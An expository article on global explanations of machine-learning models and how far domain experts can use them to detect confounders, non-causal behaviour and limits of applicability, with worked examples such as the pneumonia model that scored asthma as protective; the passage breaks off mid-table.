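# Global explanations for model validation: what a domain expert needs to infer confounders and limits of applicability

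## What inspecting a whole model is meant to reveal

A global explanation describes how a predictive model behaves or computes across all its inputs. Such descriptions matter to hospitals, banks and government departments because a model can predict well in trials for reasons that will not hold once people rely on it. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) sets a demanding standard for global explanations: a subject expert who may have had no part in building the model should be able to read one and work out what is wrong with the model. This can fail because of the model, the explanation or the expert.

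### Models, scores and explanations

A predictive model estimates an outcome from a set of inputs. In a hospital, the inputs might be a patient's age, blood pressure and past illnesses, and the outcome might be death within thirty days. Developers fit the model to training data, the records of earlier patients whose outcomes are known, by adjusting the numbers inside the model until its estimates are close to what happened. They then run the model on test data, which are records they kept out of the fitting. The proportion it gets right is its test accuracy.

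Many risk models calculate a score by adding one term for each input, with the total expressed in log-odds. If p is the probability of death, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). A score of −2 corresponds to odds of e⁻², about 0.135, and a probability of 0.135 / 1.135, or roughly 12 percent. If a history of heart failure adds 0.7 to that score, the odds roughly double and the probability rises to about 21 percent. A negative term lowers the estimated risk. The full list of terms therefore lets a reader see which conditions the model scores as dangerous and which as protective.

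That full list is a global explanation. A local explanation accounts for only one output, such as one patient's high risk score. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation as a simpler model that closely approximates the original wherever people mean to use it, while a local explanation has to match the original only within a chosen distance of a single case. In everyday use, "global explanation" also covers curves, rankings of inputs and written accounts of how a model works. Someone refused a benefit needs a local explanation to learn the grounds for that refusal and perhaps how to reverse it, while the official deciding whether to buy the system needs a global one to learn how it will treat people who have not applied yet. In the study of diseased tissue, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends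 global methods for much the same reason, to check whether a model relies on clinically relevant features across whole populations of patients.

The official's decision is a matter of validation, which is broader than accuracy. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, follows international standards in defining accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. It defines validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three components: assessing the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. Test accuracy belongs to the comparison with outcomes. The guidance mentions measures of interpretability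 under design and assumptions, and it warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

### How a high score can hide a fault

Developers often obtain their test data by splitting one dataset at random, so the training and test data come from the same hospitals, machines and record-keeping habits. If most of the sick patients were scanned on one machine and most of the healthy ones on another, both parts of the data will link scanner to disease, and a model that learns to recognise the scanner will do as well in the test as in training. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that the same artefact can survive in both samples of a random split, and the model then performs well without the competence its users attribute to it.

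In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) measured how bad this can get. They took a public collection of children's chest X-rays, a common benchmark for pneumonia detectors, and built a classifier that received only properties of the image files, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings, and not the images themselves. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on sick and healthy children, so guessing earns 0.5. When they repeatedly fitted the classifier on four fifths of the training pool and tested it on the rest, it scored 0.992. On the collection's separate test images, it scored 0.496.

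Eight image-reading networks that Vangala and colleagues trained in full scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on those separate images. Someone who compared only the scores would have preferred the classifier that had no access to a lung image. The experiment shows that a model with no medical information can score almost perfectly on a random split. It leaves open whether image-reading networks exploit the same artefact, since they receive pixels and not the file size.

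Testing on data from elsewhere worked here, but it works only for faults that vary from place to place. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a fault it cannot detect. In their example, two models detect a lung disease, one from signs of the disease and the other from the way staff position sick patients for the X-ray. If positioning goes along with the disease in every population that anyone can test, the two models make identical predictions on all available data. Because a test only compares predictions with outcomes, it cannot distinguish the models, and neither can more data of the same kind. A correct description of how they work would distinguish them, because one relies on lung tissue and the other on posture.

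This is the best argument for looking inside a model. It also shows the limits of a test score. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) makes the general point that predictive fit supports claims about performance in the contexts tested, while claims about causes need separate causal analysis.

### The claim and its origin

Shen and colleagues came to global explanations through government purchasing. They wanted to know how far experts can check an AI system against regulatory requirements, which they took from two checklists for public bodies. The first, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, governs systems that make or support administrative decisions about the public. Work on it began in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. The second, the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), is a set of guidelines for government buyers,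 developed through consultations with more than 200 people and organisations and piloted in the United Kingdom and Brazil.

Both documents call for openness about the model. The Canadian directive requires qualified experts to review higher-impact systems before they go into service, and under the Forum's guidelines, buyers should make automated decisions as transparent as possible. But apart from a test for unintended bias, the directive doesn't specify what the experts should look for in the model's workings. Shen and colleagues did so for global explanation, one of seven groups into which they sorted the technical demands of the two checklists. In section 5 of their paper, they wrote that a global explanation should let a domain expert infer that an unobserved confounder exists, that the model behaves non-causally, or that its applicability is limited.

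An unobserved confounder is an unrecorded common cause of an input and the outcome. If a dataset records who carries a cigarette lighter but not who smokes, carrying a lighter will predict lung cancer. Non-causal behaviour is a model's reliance on an input whose link to the outcome would not hold if someone changed the input or the care it triggers. The standard example is a pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective. Limits of applicability are the boundaries of the inputs, settings and uses for which people can rely on the model's outputs.

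*Communications of the ACM* published a shorter version in 2024 as *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*. It keeps the discussion of global explanations, which it calls "often useful for inspection or oversight", but omits the sentence stating the goal, so the specific, testable form of the claim is the one from 2023. That sentence may have been cut for space, since the whole article is much condensed.

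Shen and colleagues were fairly modest about what the tools could do at the time. For data in tables, developers could build models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees, sets of rules and sums of one curve per input. For neural networks, they had partial aids: training a small model to imitate a large one, ranking the inputs by importance, testing whether a human concept influences the output, or picking out groups of internal units that carry out a recognisable step. Readable models for images and sound were at an early stage. Nobody had a good way to explore a large model at different levels of detail, or to check the value judgments built into it. Under the separate heading of monitoring, Shen and colleagues also listed the unsolved problem of certifying the settings in which a system works well, which is close to the inference about limits that they hoped a reader of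 explanations could make. They left decisions about what to disclose, to whom and how often to people outside computer science, since disclosure has to be balanced against privacy and trade secrets.

### Five premises

Between a hidden fault and a better decision lie several steps, and the claim depends on every one of them:

1. The explanation is faithful: it correctly describes what the model does.
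2. The hidden problem leaves a trace in the model's behaviour.
3. The expert sees the trace as odd.
4. The expert can tell which cause produced it.
5. The finding changes what people do with the model.

Inspection works only if every step succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeded four times in five, given success in the steps before it. The whole sequence would then succeed about one time in three, so a good result on a single step guarantees little. Research has tested some steps much more than others. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness, while 11 percent included a study with users.

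An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, whether or not the model is right about the world. Oh and Jin stress that a faithful explanation of a model that relies on a spurious signal will show that reliance, which is what an inspector wants. Faithfulness is hardly an issue for a model that is a short sum of terms, because the terms are the model, but it is a real concern for a neural network. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that the common tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a method can pass some and fail others. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

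Even a perfect description of a model will miss a problem that has not affected the model. A new treatment that hospitals will adopt next year limits where a risk score fitted to last year's patients applies, but nothing in the score shows this. Other problems do affect the model without making it look strange. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts students' performance from test scores and has no record of the quality of their schooling. Good schools raise both the scores and later performance, so the fitted weight on test scores is larger than it would be if the data included schooling. An expert who expects a positive weight is unlikely to notice the problem, because only the size of the weight is distorted and few people know what the size should be.

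Even when the trace is plainer, the explanation does not label it as a fault. Oh and Jin discuss networks that detected a viral lung infection from X-rays partly by the left-and-right markers on the film. Maps of the regions that influenced the networks highlighted those markers in the same way as clouded lung. Telling the two apart required knowing how hospitals had gathered the images and what radiologists examine. Shen and colleagues took such knowledge for granted by assuming from the outset that enough qualified AI and domain experts would be available. Their paper therefore assesses the tools and offers no evidence on how often experts notice what the tools display.

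An expert who notices that something is off may still not know why, a difficulty that Mukundan and colleagues set out formally. If o is everything the data record and z is something hidden, then any rule q(z | o) for how z varies with o gives a joint distribution, p(o) · q(z | o), that sums over z to exactly p(o). Every such rule fits the data equally well, so collecting more records of the same kind cannot show which is right. A hundred reported infections may mean two hundred real ones of which doctors caught half, or a thousand of which they caught a tenth. Similarly, an illness that appears to lower risk may reflect better treatment, selective admission or a quirk of record-keeping, and the model's curve can look the same in each case. The expert needs knowledge from outside the data to tell these explanations apart. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that monitoring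 checks can identify new confounders if the causal structure of the environment is already known.

Finally, someone has to act on the explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that people often generate explanations and then discard them, and 38 percent of their respondents reported trouble fitting explanations into their work. The sample was small and may have drawn people who already favoured the methods; about three quarters called them at least moderately helpful. The bank regulators treat action as an organisational matter. In their guidance, they ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. An outside physician may well have the expertise and independence but no means of stopping a hospital from using the model.

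## Kinds of whole-model explanation and what each leaves out

Physicians have views about each input in a table of patient data, such as age, blood pressure or number of earlier admissions, so most global explanations of models that use such data cover the inputs one by one. A single pixel means nothing to a radiologist, so for image models researchers look for concepts and internal features instead. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Others are called black boxes because nobody can follow their arithmetic. Developers have to compute a summary of these models from their outputs, and the summary can be inaccurate.

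### Additive models

A score that adds a fixed amount for each condition is the simplest case of a generalized additive model. The general form replaces the fixed amounts with curves:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for death within thirty days is the probability of death. The link function g converts it to the scale on which the terms add up, usually log-odds. b₀ is a baseline, and the shape function f_j is a curve that shows how much input j adds to the score at each of its values. To score a patient, the computer looks up one number on each curve and adds them to b₀. On the log-odds scale, a rise in the age curve between 60 and 70 multiplies the odds by the same factor for every patient, whatever their other inputs.

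Older additive models used smooth curves. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented a software package whose main method, the explainable boosting machine, builds the curves from small decision trees. It fits a shallow tree to the model's current errors using only the first input, and adds a small fraction of that tree to the input's curve. It does the same for each remaining input in turn, then repeats the cycle for up to thousands of rounds. Each tree uses only one input, which keeps interactions out of the model, as *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains. Despite this restriction, the method matched or beat the black-box models on four of five datasets in Nori and colleagues' tests. The trees for each input add up to a single curve shaped like a staircase. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors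 for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) used curves of this kind to study births.

A sum of single-input curves cannot represent a drug that is dangerous only in patients with kidney disease. The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

An expert can read each pair term as a coloured grid. The software searches automatically for useful pairs but not for triples. A developer can add a three-way term by hand, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that the global explanation does not display such terms, so the explanation is then incomplete.

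How a developer fits the curves also affects what an expert can find in them. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted several kinds of additive model to the records of about 24,500 intensive-care patients. One input measured how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Staff rarely measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The boosted trees showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which would make a physician suspicious. A model with smooth curves, almost as accurate, spread the drop over the range from 300 to 600. The boosted trees also showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which the smooth curves missed. These dips probably occur because physicians treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

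Jagged curves have the opposite weakness, in that they can show jumps that aren't in the true relationship. When Chang and colleagues simulated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the boosted trees still produced a jump at 225. A jump is therefore a reason to check the records, but it does not prove there is an artefact.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The computer checks them in order and stops at the first that fits. A made-up list for pneumonia risk might be: if blood oxygen is low, high; otherwise, if the patient is over 80, medium; otherwise, if the patient has heart failure, low; otherwise, very low. An expert can see the exact thresholds and count how many patients each rule applies to.

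In its place in the list, the rule about heart failure covers only patients aged 80 or younger with normal oxygen, and it ranks them above all remaining patients. Read without that context, it looks absurd. Krishnamoorthy (2026) makes the general point in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* that a rule in an ordered list can be interpreted only on the condition that no earlier rule applied. A reader of the fortieth rule has to keep thirty-nine exceptions in mind, so a bad rule is hardest to notice near the bottom.

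Some models use unordered rules and add up the weights of all the rules that match. Such rules can contradict one another. In a model fitted to measurements of crabs, Krishnamoorthy found two rules with nearly the same conditions that applied to nearly the same animals, one with a weight of −1.23 and the other with +0.17. Neither weight alone shows what the model predicts for those animals. As many as 35 rules applied to a single crab.

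### Curves computed from a black box

The most popular way to get a curve out of a black box is partial dependence. To find its value at age 60, a developer sets the age of everyone in the dataset to 60, leaves their other inputs alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. Doing this for a range of ages gives the curve. For input j at the value v, with n people in the data,

PD_j(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, the other inputs of person i)

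*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced a newer alternative, accumulated local effects. The developer divides the range of ages into short intervals. For people whose real age is between 60 and 62, for example, the developer computes how much the model's output changes when their age goes from 60 to 62, then averages the changes. Adding up these averages from the youngest interval to the oldest gives the curve. In symbols, the curve is the integral of E[∂f/∂x_j | x_j = z] over z, shifted so that its mean is zero. For a curve with 50 points, partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs of the model as this method.

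If the black box is additive, both methods recover its shape functions, up to a constant. An expert can then look for the same oddities as in a transparent model, but needs further causal assumptions to read either curve as the effect of changing the input in a real patient. If the black box is not additive, each curve averages over people for whom the input has different effects, so a helpful effect in one group can hide a harmful effect in another.

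Both methods extend to grids for pairs of inputs, which are easy to misread. Apley fitted boosted trees to US census data on about 30,000 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The grid for age and working hours contained only the effect left after subtracting the single-input curves. For 75-year-olds, it fell by 0.5 log-odds as the working week went from 35 to 80 hours, which could be misread as longer hours lowering their predicted chance of high earnings. With the curve for hours added back, their score rose by about 0.6.

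### Rankings of inputs

When a model has hundreds of inputs, nobody looks at every curve, so developers rank the inputs instead. Permutation importance ranks them by how much the model's error grows when one input's values are shuffled among patients. A large increase means the model depends on that input, which may be all the expert needs to know if the input is a hospital's scanner code. But the increase doesn't show whether high values raise or lower the predicted risk.

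Shapley values, which come from game theory, begin with a single patient. Let v(u) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set u have the patient's values and the rest vary. The share of input j is

φ_j = Σ_u [ |u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(u together with j) − v(u) ]

where u runs over all sets of the other inputs and d is the number of inputs. In words, a developer reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, notes how much the expected output moves when input j comes up, and averages over every possible order. The shares add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, point out that this neat property is useless for a global ranking, because averaging the shares over all patients gives about zero for the inputs' total. Developers therefore average the absolute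 values, which removes the sign and with it the direction of the effect.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, tested how much this choice of average matters. They interviewed ten developers experienced with explanation tools, and all ten used the ranking by mean absolute value, though some knew it could mislead. They then ranked the inputs of a census income model in other ways. Capital loss came eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, the gap between its largest and smallest contributions, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain came third by mean absolute value but was among the three most important inputs for only 20 percent of people, while hours worked, which had a much smaller mean, was among the top three for 34 percent.

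Seven of the developers then compared four rankings side by side. They became less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the single ranking had made the developers overconfident. An unfamiliar ranking led one of them to find a group of patients in a health survey with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably reflects missing or mistyped values. Several doubted that they would find time for such comparisons at work. The study was small, and most participants were developers, not experts on the model's subject.

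### Surrogates

A developer can also train a readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box. In *RuleMatrix*, Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) used a rule list as the surrogate. They estimated how the inputs are distributed, drew many artificial cases from that distribution, labeled them with the black box, and trained the rule list on those labels. The artificial cases matter because the surrogate should also imitate the black box on people who are not in the original data. They measured fidelity as the share of cases in which the two models give the same answer.

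For numerical scores, the usual measure of fit is R-squared. With f for the black box and s for the surrogate,

R² = 1 − Var(f − s) / Var(f)

An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces all the variation in the model's output. Because R² is calculated here against the model's output rather than patient outcomes, a high value shows that the surrogate is faithful to the model but doesn't show that the model is right.

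R² is an average, so it can be high even when a surrogate misses a large error that affects few patients. Suppose the scores of a risk model have a variance of 1, and the model wrongly subtracts 2 from the log-odds of the one patient in a hundred who has a rare disease. That cuts their odds by a factor of more than seven. A surrogate that copies everything except this subtraction, the model's worst fault, leaves a variance of 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.04, unexplained, so its R² is 0.96.

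### An interaction that the curves cannot show

A toy model shows how an interaction affects the summaries. Suppose organ donors and recipients each have one of two tissue types, coded +1 and −1. The types are equally common in both groups, a donor's type is independent of the recipient's, and a transplant succeeds exactly when the two match. A model that has learned this computes f = x₁ · x₂, where x₁ is the donor's type and x₂ is the recipient's, so the output is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

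To get the partial dependence for a donor of type +1, the developer averages f over recipients. Half of them match and half do not, so the average is zero. It is also zero for a donor of type −1 and for recipients of either type, so both curves are flat. For a matching pair, whose output is 1, revealing the donor's type first leaves the expected output at 0, while revealing it second raises the expected output from 0 to 1. The donor's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.5. For a mismatched pair it is −0.5.

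| Summary | Donor's type | Recipient's type |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | flat at 0 | flat at 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | flat at 0 | flat at 0 |
| Average Shapley value | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling the input | 50 points | 50 points |

An expert who saw only the curves would conclude that the model ignores tissue type. The absolute Shapley values and the shuffling test show that the model uses it, but not that the types have to match. Both would be the same for a model that preferred mismatches. The best additive surrogate is a constant with an R² of zero, so the reader can at least tell that something is missing. A grid for the pair shows the full rule, but multiplying in a third input of the same kind would make every pair grid flat too.

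Such perfect cancellation is an extreme case. In milder cases, an input that raises the risk in one group and lowers it in another gets a curve flatter than its effect in either group, and a reader cannot tell from the gentle slope that this has happened.

### Correlated inputs and impossible patients

Partial dependence can also mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model's inputs include sex, age and pregnancy. To compute the partial dependence on pregnancy, a developer marks every patient as pregnant, including men and 85-year-old women, and averages the predicted risks. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for one is arbitrary, but it counts as much in the average as any other output.

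Apley showed the problem with 200 simulated cases in which two inputs were always nearly equal. The true outcome was x₁ + x₂², and the model was a decision tree with 100 end points. The partial dependence curve was far too high where x₁ was small, because the average included the tree's outputs for combinations of small x₁ and large x₂ that never occurred in the data. The accumulated local effects curves came close to the true ones because the method moves each case only a short distance from its actual values. Neural networks gave the same result over 50 repetitions, and in many of them the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be much use.

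Permutation importance and the common form of Shapley values can also test the model on unrealistic cases, because both combine one patient's values with another's. *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (König, 2023) cites a range of work against testing models on such cases at all. The alternative is to vary an input only within the values that are plausible given the other inputs, but König notes that estimating these values is difficult and resource-intensive.

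Respecting the correlations between inputs also produces errors, as Zhu and Apley show with a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs. If two inputs have a correlation ρ, the importance of each falls in proportion to 1 − ρ² when the shuffling respects the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, each input's importance is about a tenth of what it would be if the inputs were independent, though the model's weights are the same. An inspector could therefore overlook a shortcut whose weight will matter a great deal if the correlation breaks down at the next hospital. Shapley values that respect the correlation can also assign importance to an input that the model doesn't use. With a correlation of 0.9 and one of the two weights set to zero, Zhu and Apley's formulas (which average the squared values) give the unused input about half the importance of the used one.

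So the right method depends on what the expert wants to know. An expert who wants to know whether the model uses an input needs a method that varies that input by itself, even if this produces some patients who could not exist. An expert who wants to know the shape of an input's effect on a hospital's actual patients is safer using accumulated local effects.

### Many models fit the same data

Even an exact explanation describes only one model, and other models may predict equally well in a different way. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss, or average error, is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest found.

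Chang and colleagues compared several additive models on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants in Florida that researchers often use to study racial bias. The models predicted reoffending almost equally well, with an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender) between 74.2 and 74.5 percent. Yet one had a strong effect for race and another had almost none. The model with almost no race effect came from a method that concentrates on a few strong inputs. They warn that such a method can move a racial pattern into correlated inputs, where a reader won't recognise it. They prefer methods that spread the weight over many inputs because these reveal more, but they concede that there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the causes.

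Rules can differ just as much. Krishnamoorthy (2026) took a rule-based model of breast tumours, removed one input at a time and refitted the model to the same patients. One rule in the original model combined limits on the perimeter and concavity of the cell nuclei with a limit on how much their radius varied. When an input that was not part of this rule was removed, the refitted model limited the variation in area instead of radius. The two rules picked out the same patients and had nearly the same weight. In a model of heart disease, a threshold on one test result was replaced by a threshold on that result multiplied by blood pressure, and the two groups of patients overlapped by 94 percent. None of the ten alternative models lost more than 0.01 of AUC on new patients, but the alternatives for breast tumours ranked patients differently by risk.

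One response is to explain many good models at once. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) computes partial dependence over a whole set of near-optimal models, based on more than 34,000 questionnaire scores. The spread of the curves shows which patterns the data firmly support. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which studies models that predict from gene activity, questions whether researchers should merge such explanations before checking that they belong together. Merging can mislead, because if half of the models rely on one gene and half on another, the average gives each gene half the weight, and no model in the set works like that. More data may help. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a 2023 analysis by Poiret and colleagues found that explanations tended to become more stable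 as the training set grew.

Equally accurate models can have different curves, which is a reason not to draw conclusions about the disease from one model's curves. A hospital still has reason to inspect the model it is considering, because that model would score its patients. But a vendor with ten equally accurate models can submit the one whose curves look least suspicious.

### Faithfulness against brevity

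The shortest useful explanation is a list of the inputs that determine the output. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define the error of such a list K as the probability that the model gives different answers to two random people who agree on every input in K. If the error is zero, the list is sufficient, meaning that nothing else affects the output. In the transplant example, the donor's type alone has an error of one half, no better than an empty list, while the two types together have an error of zero. A search that adds the most helpful input at each step therefore finds no first input that reduces the error. When Koriche and Bounia ran such a search on models of this kind, it found the best list in 7 of 120 runs.

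Their own algorithm looks for combinations directly and succeeded in all 130 runs, but it is slow. For lists of five inputs out of 8 to 20, a run took between 4 and 41 minutes, while the stepwise search took a fraction of a second. With about 60 inputs it took several hours, and the accuracy guarantee became useless because the error it allowed was larger than the improvement any list could offer. On the real datasets, the stepwise search was never more than 0.018 worse than the best list, so the extra hours mainly guard against missing hidden interactions. Both methods also treat the inputs as independent, so impossible patients appear again.

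Short lists of questions leave out a lot. For a credit model with 20 inputs, the best list of three yes-or-no questions covered the applicant's checking account, loan length and savings, and had an error of 0.247. Two applicants with the same three answers would still get different decisions from the model about a quarter of the time.

Complete descriptions can be too long for a reviewer to check carefully. Krishnamoorthy counted the conditions a reviewer would have to read to check a whole model. On a heart disease dataset, an explainable boosting machine had 370 and a black box of boosted trees had 1,247. On recordings of brain activity with 178 inputs, the explainable boosting machine had 145,155, almost three times as many as a random forest, a black box that combines many large trees. These figures overstate the effort because they count every step of a curve that a reader takes in at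 a glance, and Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that they do not measure mental work. Even so, a reviewer would not study all 178 curves and their pair grids with equal care.

Surrogates can fall anywhere between these extremes. Ming and colleagues describe a choice between a small model that imitates the black box badly and a close imitation that is too large to understand, such as a tree with more than 100 nodes. They tried to avoid this choice with a display that lets the reader hide rules that cover few cases or that the model is unsure of. This makes a long list manageable, but a fault that affects only a few patients is likely to be in one of the hidden rules. Anyone who shortens an explanation should therefore report how well the short version fits each group of patients, because a small group barely affects the overall fit.

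## Unobserved confounders and the traces they leave

A complete and exact description of a model shows how much each value of each input adds to the score, but not why the training records contain the pattern behind that number. An expert who reads that asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying has to infer the cause, and several very different causes would give the model the same term.

### Confounders and three problems that resemble them

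In a causal diagram, an arrow from A to B means that a change in A would change B. A confounder is a common cause, so it has an arrow to each of its effects, as smoking does in the lighter example:

lighter ← smoking → lung cancer

Lighters do not cause cancer, so confiscating them would not prevent it. If the dataset records who smokes, a model can account for smoking, and lighters lose their predictive value.

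A mediator is a step on the way from the input to the outcome:

asthma → intensive care → survival

This link is causal because asthma changes the care patients receive, which changes the outcome. But the link lasts only as long as doctors keep giving that care.

Selection is a problem when the input affects who gets into the dataset. Suppose pneumonia kills 20 percent of severe cases and 2 percent of mild ones, with or without asthma. Of 900 asthmatics with pneumonia, 400 have severe cases and 500 have mild ones, and the hospital admits them all as a precaution. Of 900 pneumonia patients without asthma and with the same mix of severity, it admits all 400 severe cases but only 320 of the mild ones. Ninety of the admitted asthmatics die (10 percent), compared with about 86 of the 720 other admitted patients (12 percent). Asthma therefore looks protective in the hospital's records, although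 it has no effect on the risk of death.

A coding artefact comes from how people turned events into data. If clerks enter "no asthma" whenever a chart does not mention asthma, the entry reflects how thorough the chart is as well as the patient's health.

All four problems could produce a negative asthma term:

| Problem | Diagram | How asthma could come to look protective |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved confounder | asthma diagnosis ← regular doctor → survival | People with a regular doctor are more likely to have a diagnosis on file and to get help early |
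| Unrecorded mediator | asthma → intensive care → survival | Doctors treat asthmatics more aggressively |
| Selection | asthma → admission ← severity | Hospitals admit asthmatics with milder pneumonia |
| Coding artefact | true asthma → recorded asthma ← severity | Patients too ill to give a history go down as having no asthma |

Machine-learning papers often call all of these confounding. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for the effects of treatments that doctors give because of a test result, although these effects mediate the link between the result and death. Each problem has a different remedy. Adding a confounder to the model removes a false link, whereas adding a mediator changes the question from how asthmatics fare under current care to how they fare compared with people who get the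 same care. Correcting for selection requires data on the people who are missing, and correcting a coding artefact requires better records.

### The pneumonia study

In the 1990s, a project centred on the University of Pittsburgh looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 inputs, including age, past illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. About 11 percent of the patients died.

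*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) later described what happened when the project considered a clinical trial. A program that learned if-then rules had produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The neural networks were more accurate than the rules and had presumably picked up the same pattern. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, but it rejected them because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained. It used logistic regression instead, where a wrong weight was at least visible.

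Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with boosted trees to the same data, using 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, a random forest 0.846 and a black box of boosted trees 0.849. The additive model reached 0.854 with single-input curves alone and 0.858 with ten pair terms added, so on this problem the readable model was no less accurate than the others.

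Its asthma term was negative, as the old rule would suggest. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which the original project had not noticed. Lengerich and colleagues refitted the same data and found that the odds of death were more than 30 percent lower with chest pain, 20 percent lower with asthma and 18 percent lower with chronic lung disease. The last two correspond to terms of about −0.2 in log-odds. The estimates varied little between types of model, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of the fitting method.

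The usual explanation is that hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Caruana and colleagues state this as fact, but Caruana's later account, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), is more cautious. There, the project's doctors said that asthmatics probably sought help sooner and were probably admitted at once, possibly even to intensive care, and so did better. None of the 46 inputs records intensive care, so the explanation rests on the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals work. If they were right, the best-known example of a hidden confounder in this field is, strictly speaking, an unrecorded mediator.

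Other diseases offer some evidence on what protects asthmatics. In *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (2013), which covers the 2009 flu pandemic, asthmatics were again less likely to die or need intensive care. Myles and colleagues attributed this to the steroids that many asthmatics already inhaled and to admission within about four days of the first symptoms. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* reports American data from the same pandemic. Hospitals gave steroids by mouth or drip to 61 percent of asthmatics and 29 percent of others, but gave antiviral drugs to both groups about equally often. Among patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in Spain, asthmatics had 27 percent lower odds of death, according to *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*.

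The pattern also appears among people who are all critically ill. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that patients with severe sepsis died at about two thirds the usual rate if they had stable asthma. Quicker admission to intensive care can hardly explain all of that difference. None of these studies concerns the pneumonia patients of the 1980s, but together they suggest that the usual explanation is incomplete. The details would matter for the project's purpose because patients sent home would still have their inhalers but would not receive intensive care.

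To explain the chest-pain term, Caruana suggests that people with a history of chest pain, like people with heart disease, watch their breathing and already have doctors. But the corresponding input in the tables of Cooper and colleagues is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain, felt when breathing in, that pneumonia itself can cause. If that is what the hospitals recorded, the input is a symptom of the current illness and needs a different explanation. A reader who saw only the label on the curve would have no reason to suspect that the pain might be a symptom of pneumonia.

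### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that 10 percent of hospitalized asthmatics die of pneumonia and 12 percent of other patients do. A model with no other relevant inputs gives asthma a term of ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.12/0.88), which is −0.2. Hospitals could collect exactly these records in two different situations. In the first, asthma is dangerous, but every asthmatic gets intensive care, without which 30 percent of them would die. In the second, asthma is harmless and intensive care makes no difference to asthmatics. They die less often only because the asthmatics whom hospitals admit have milder cases, as in the example of the 900 patients.

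| | Asthma dangerous | Asthma harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among hospitalized asthmatics | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths among other patients | 12% | 12% |
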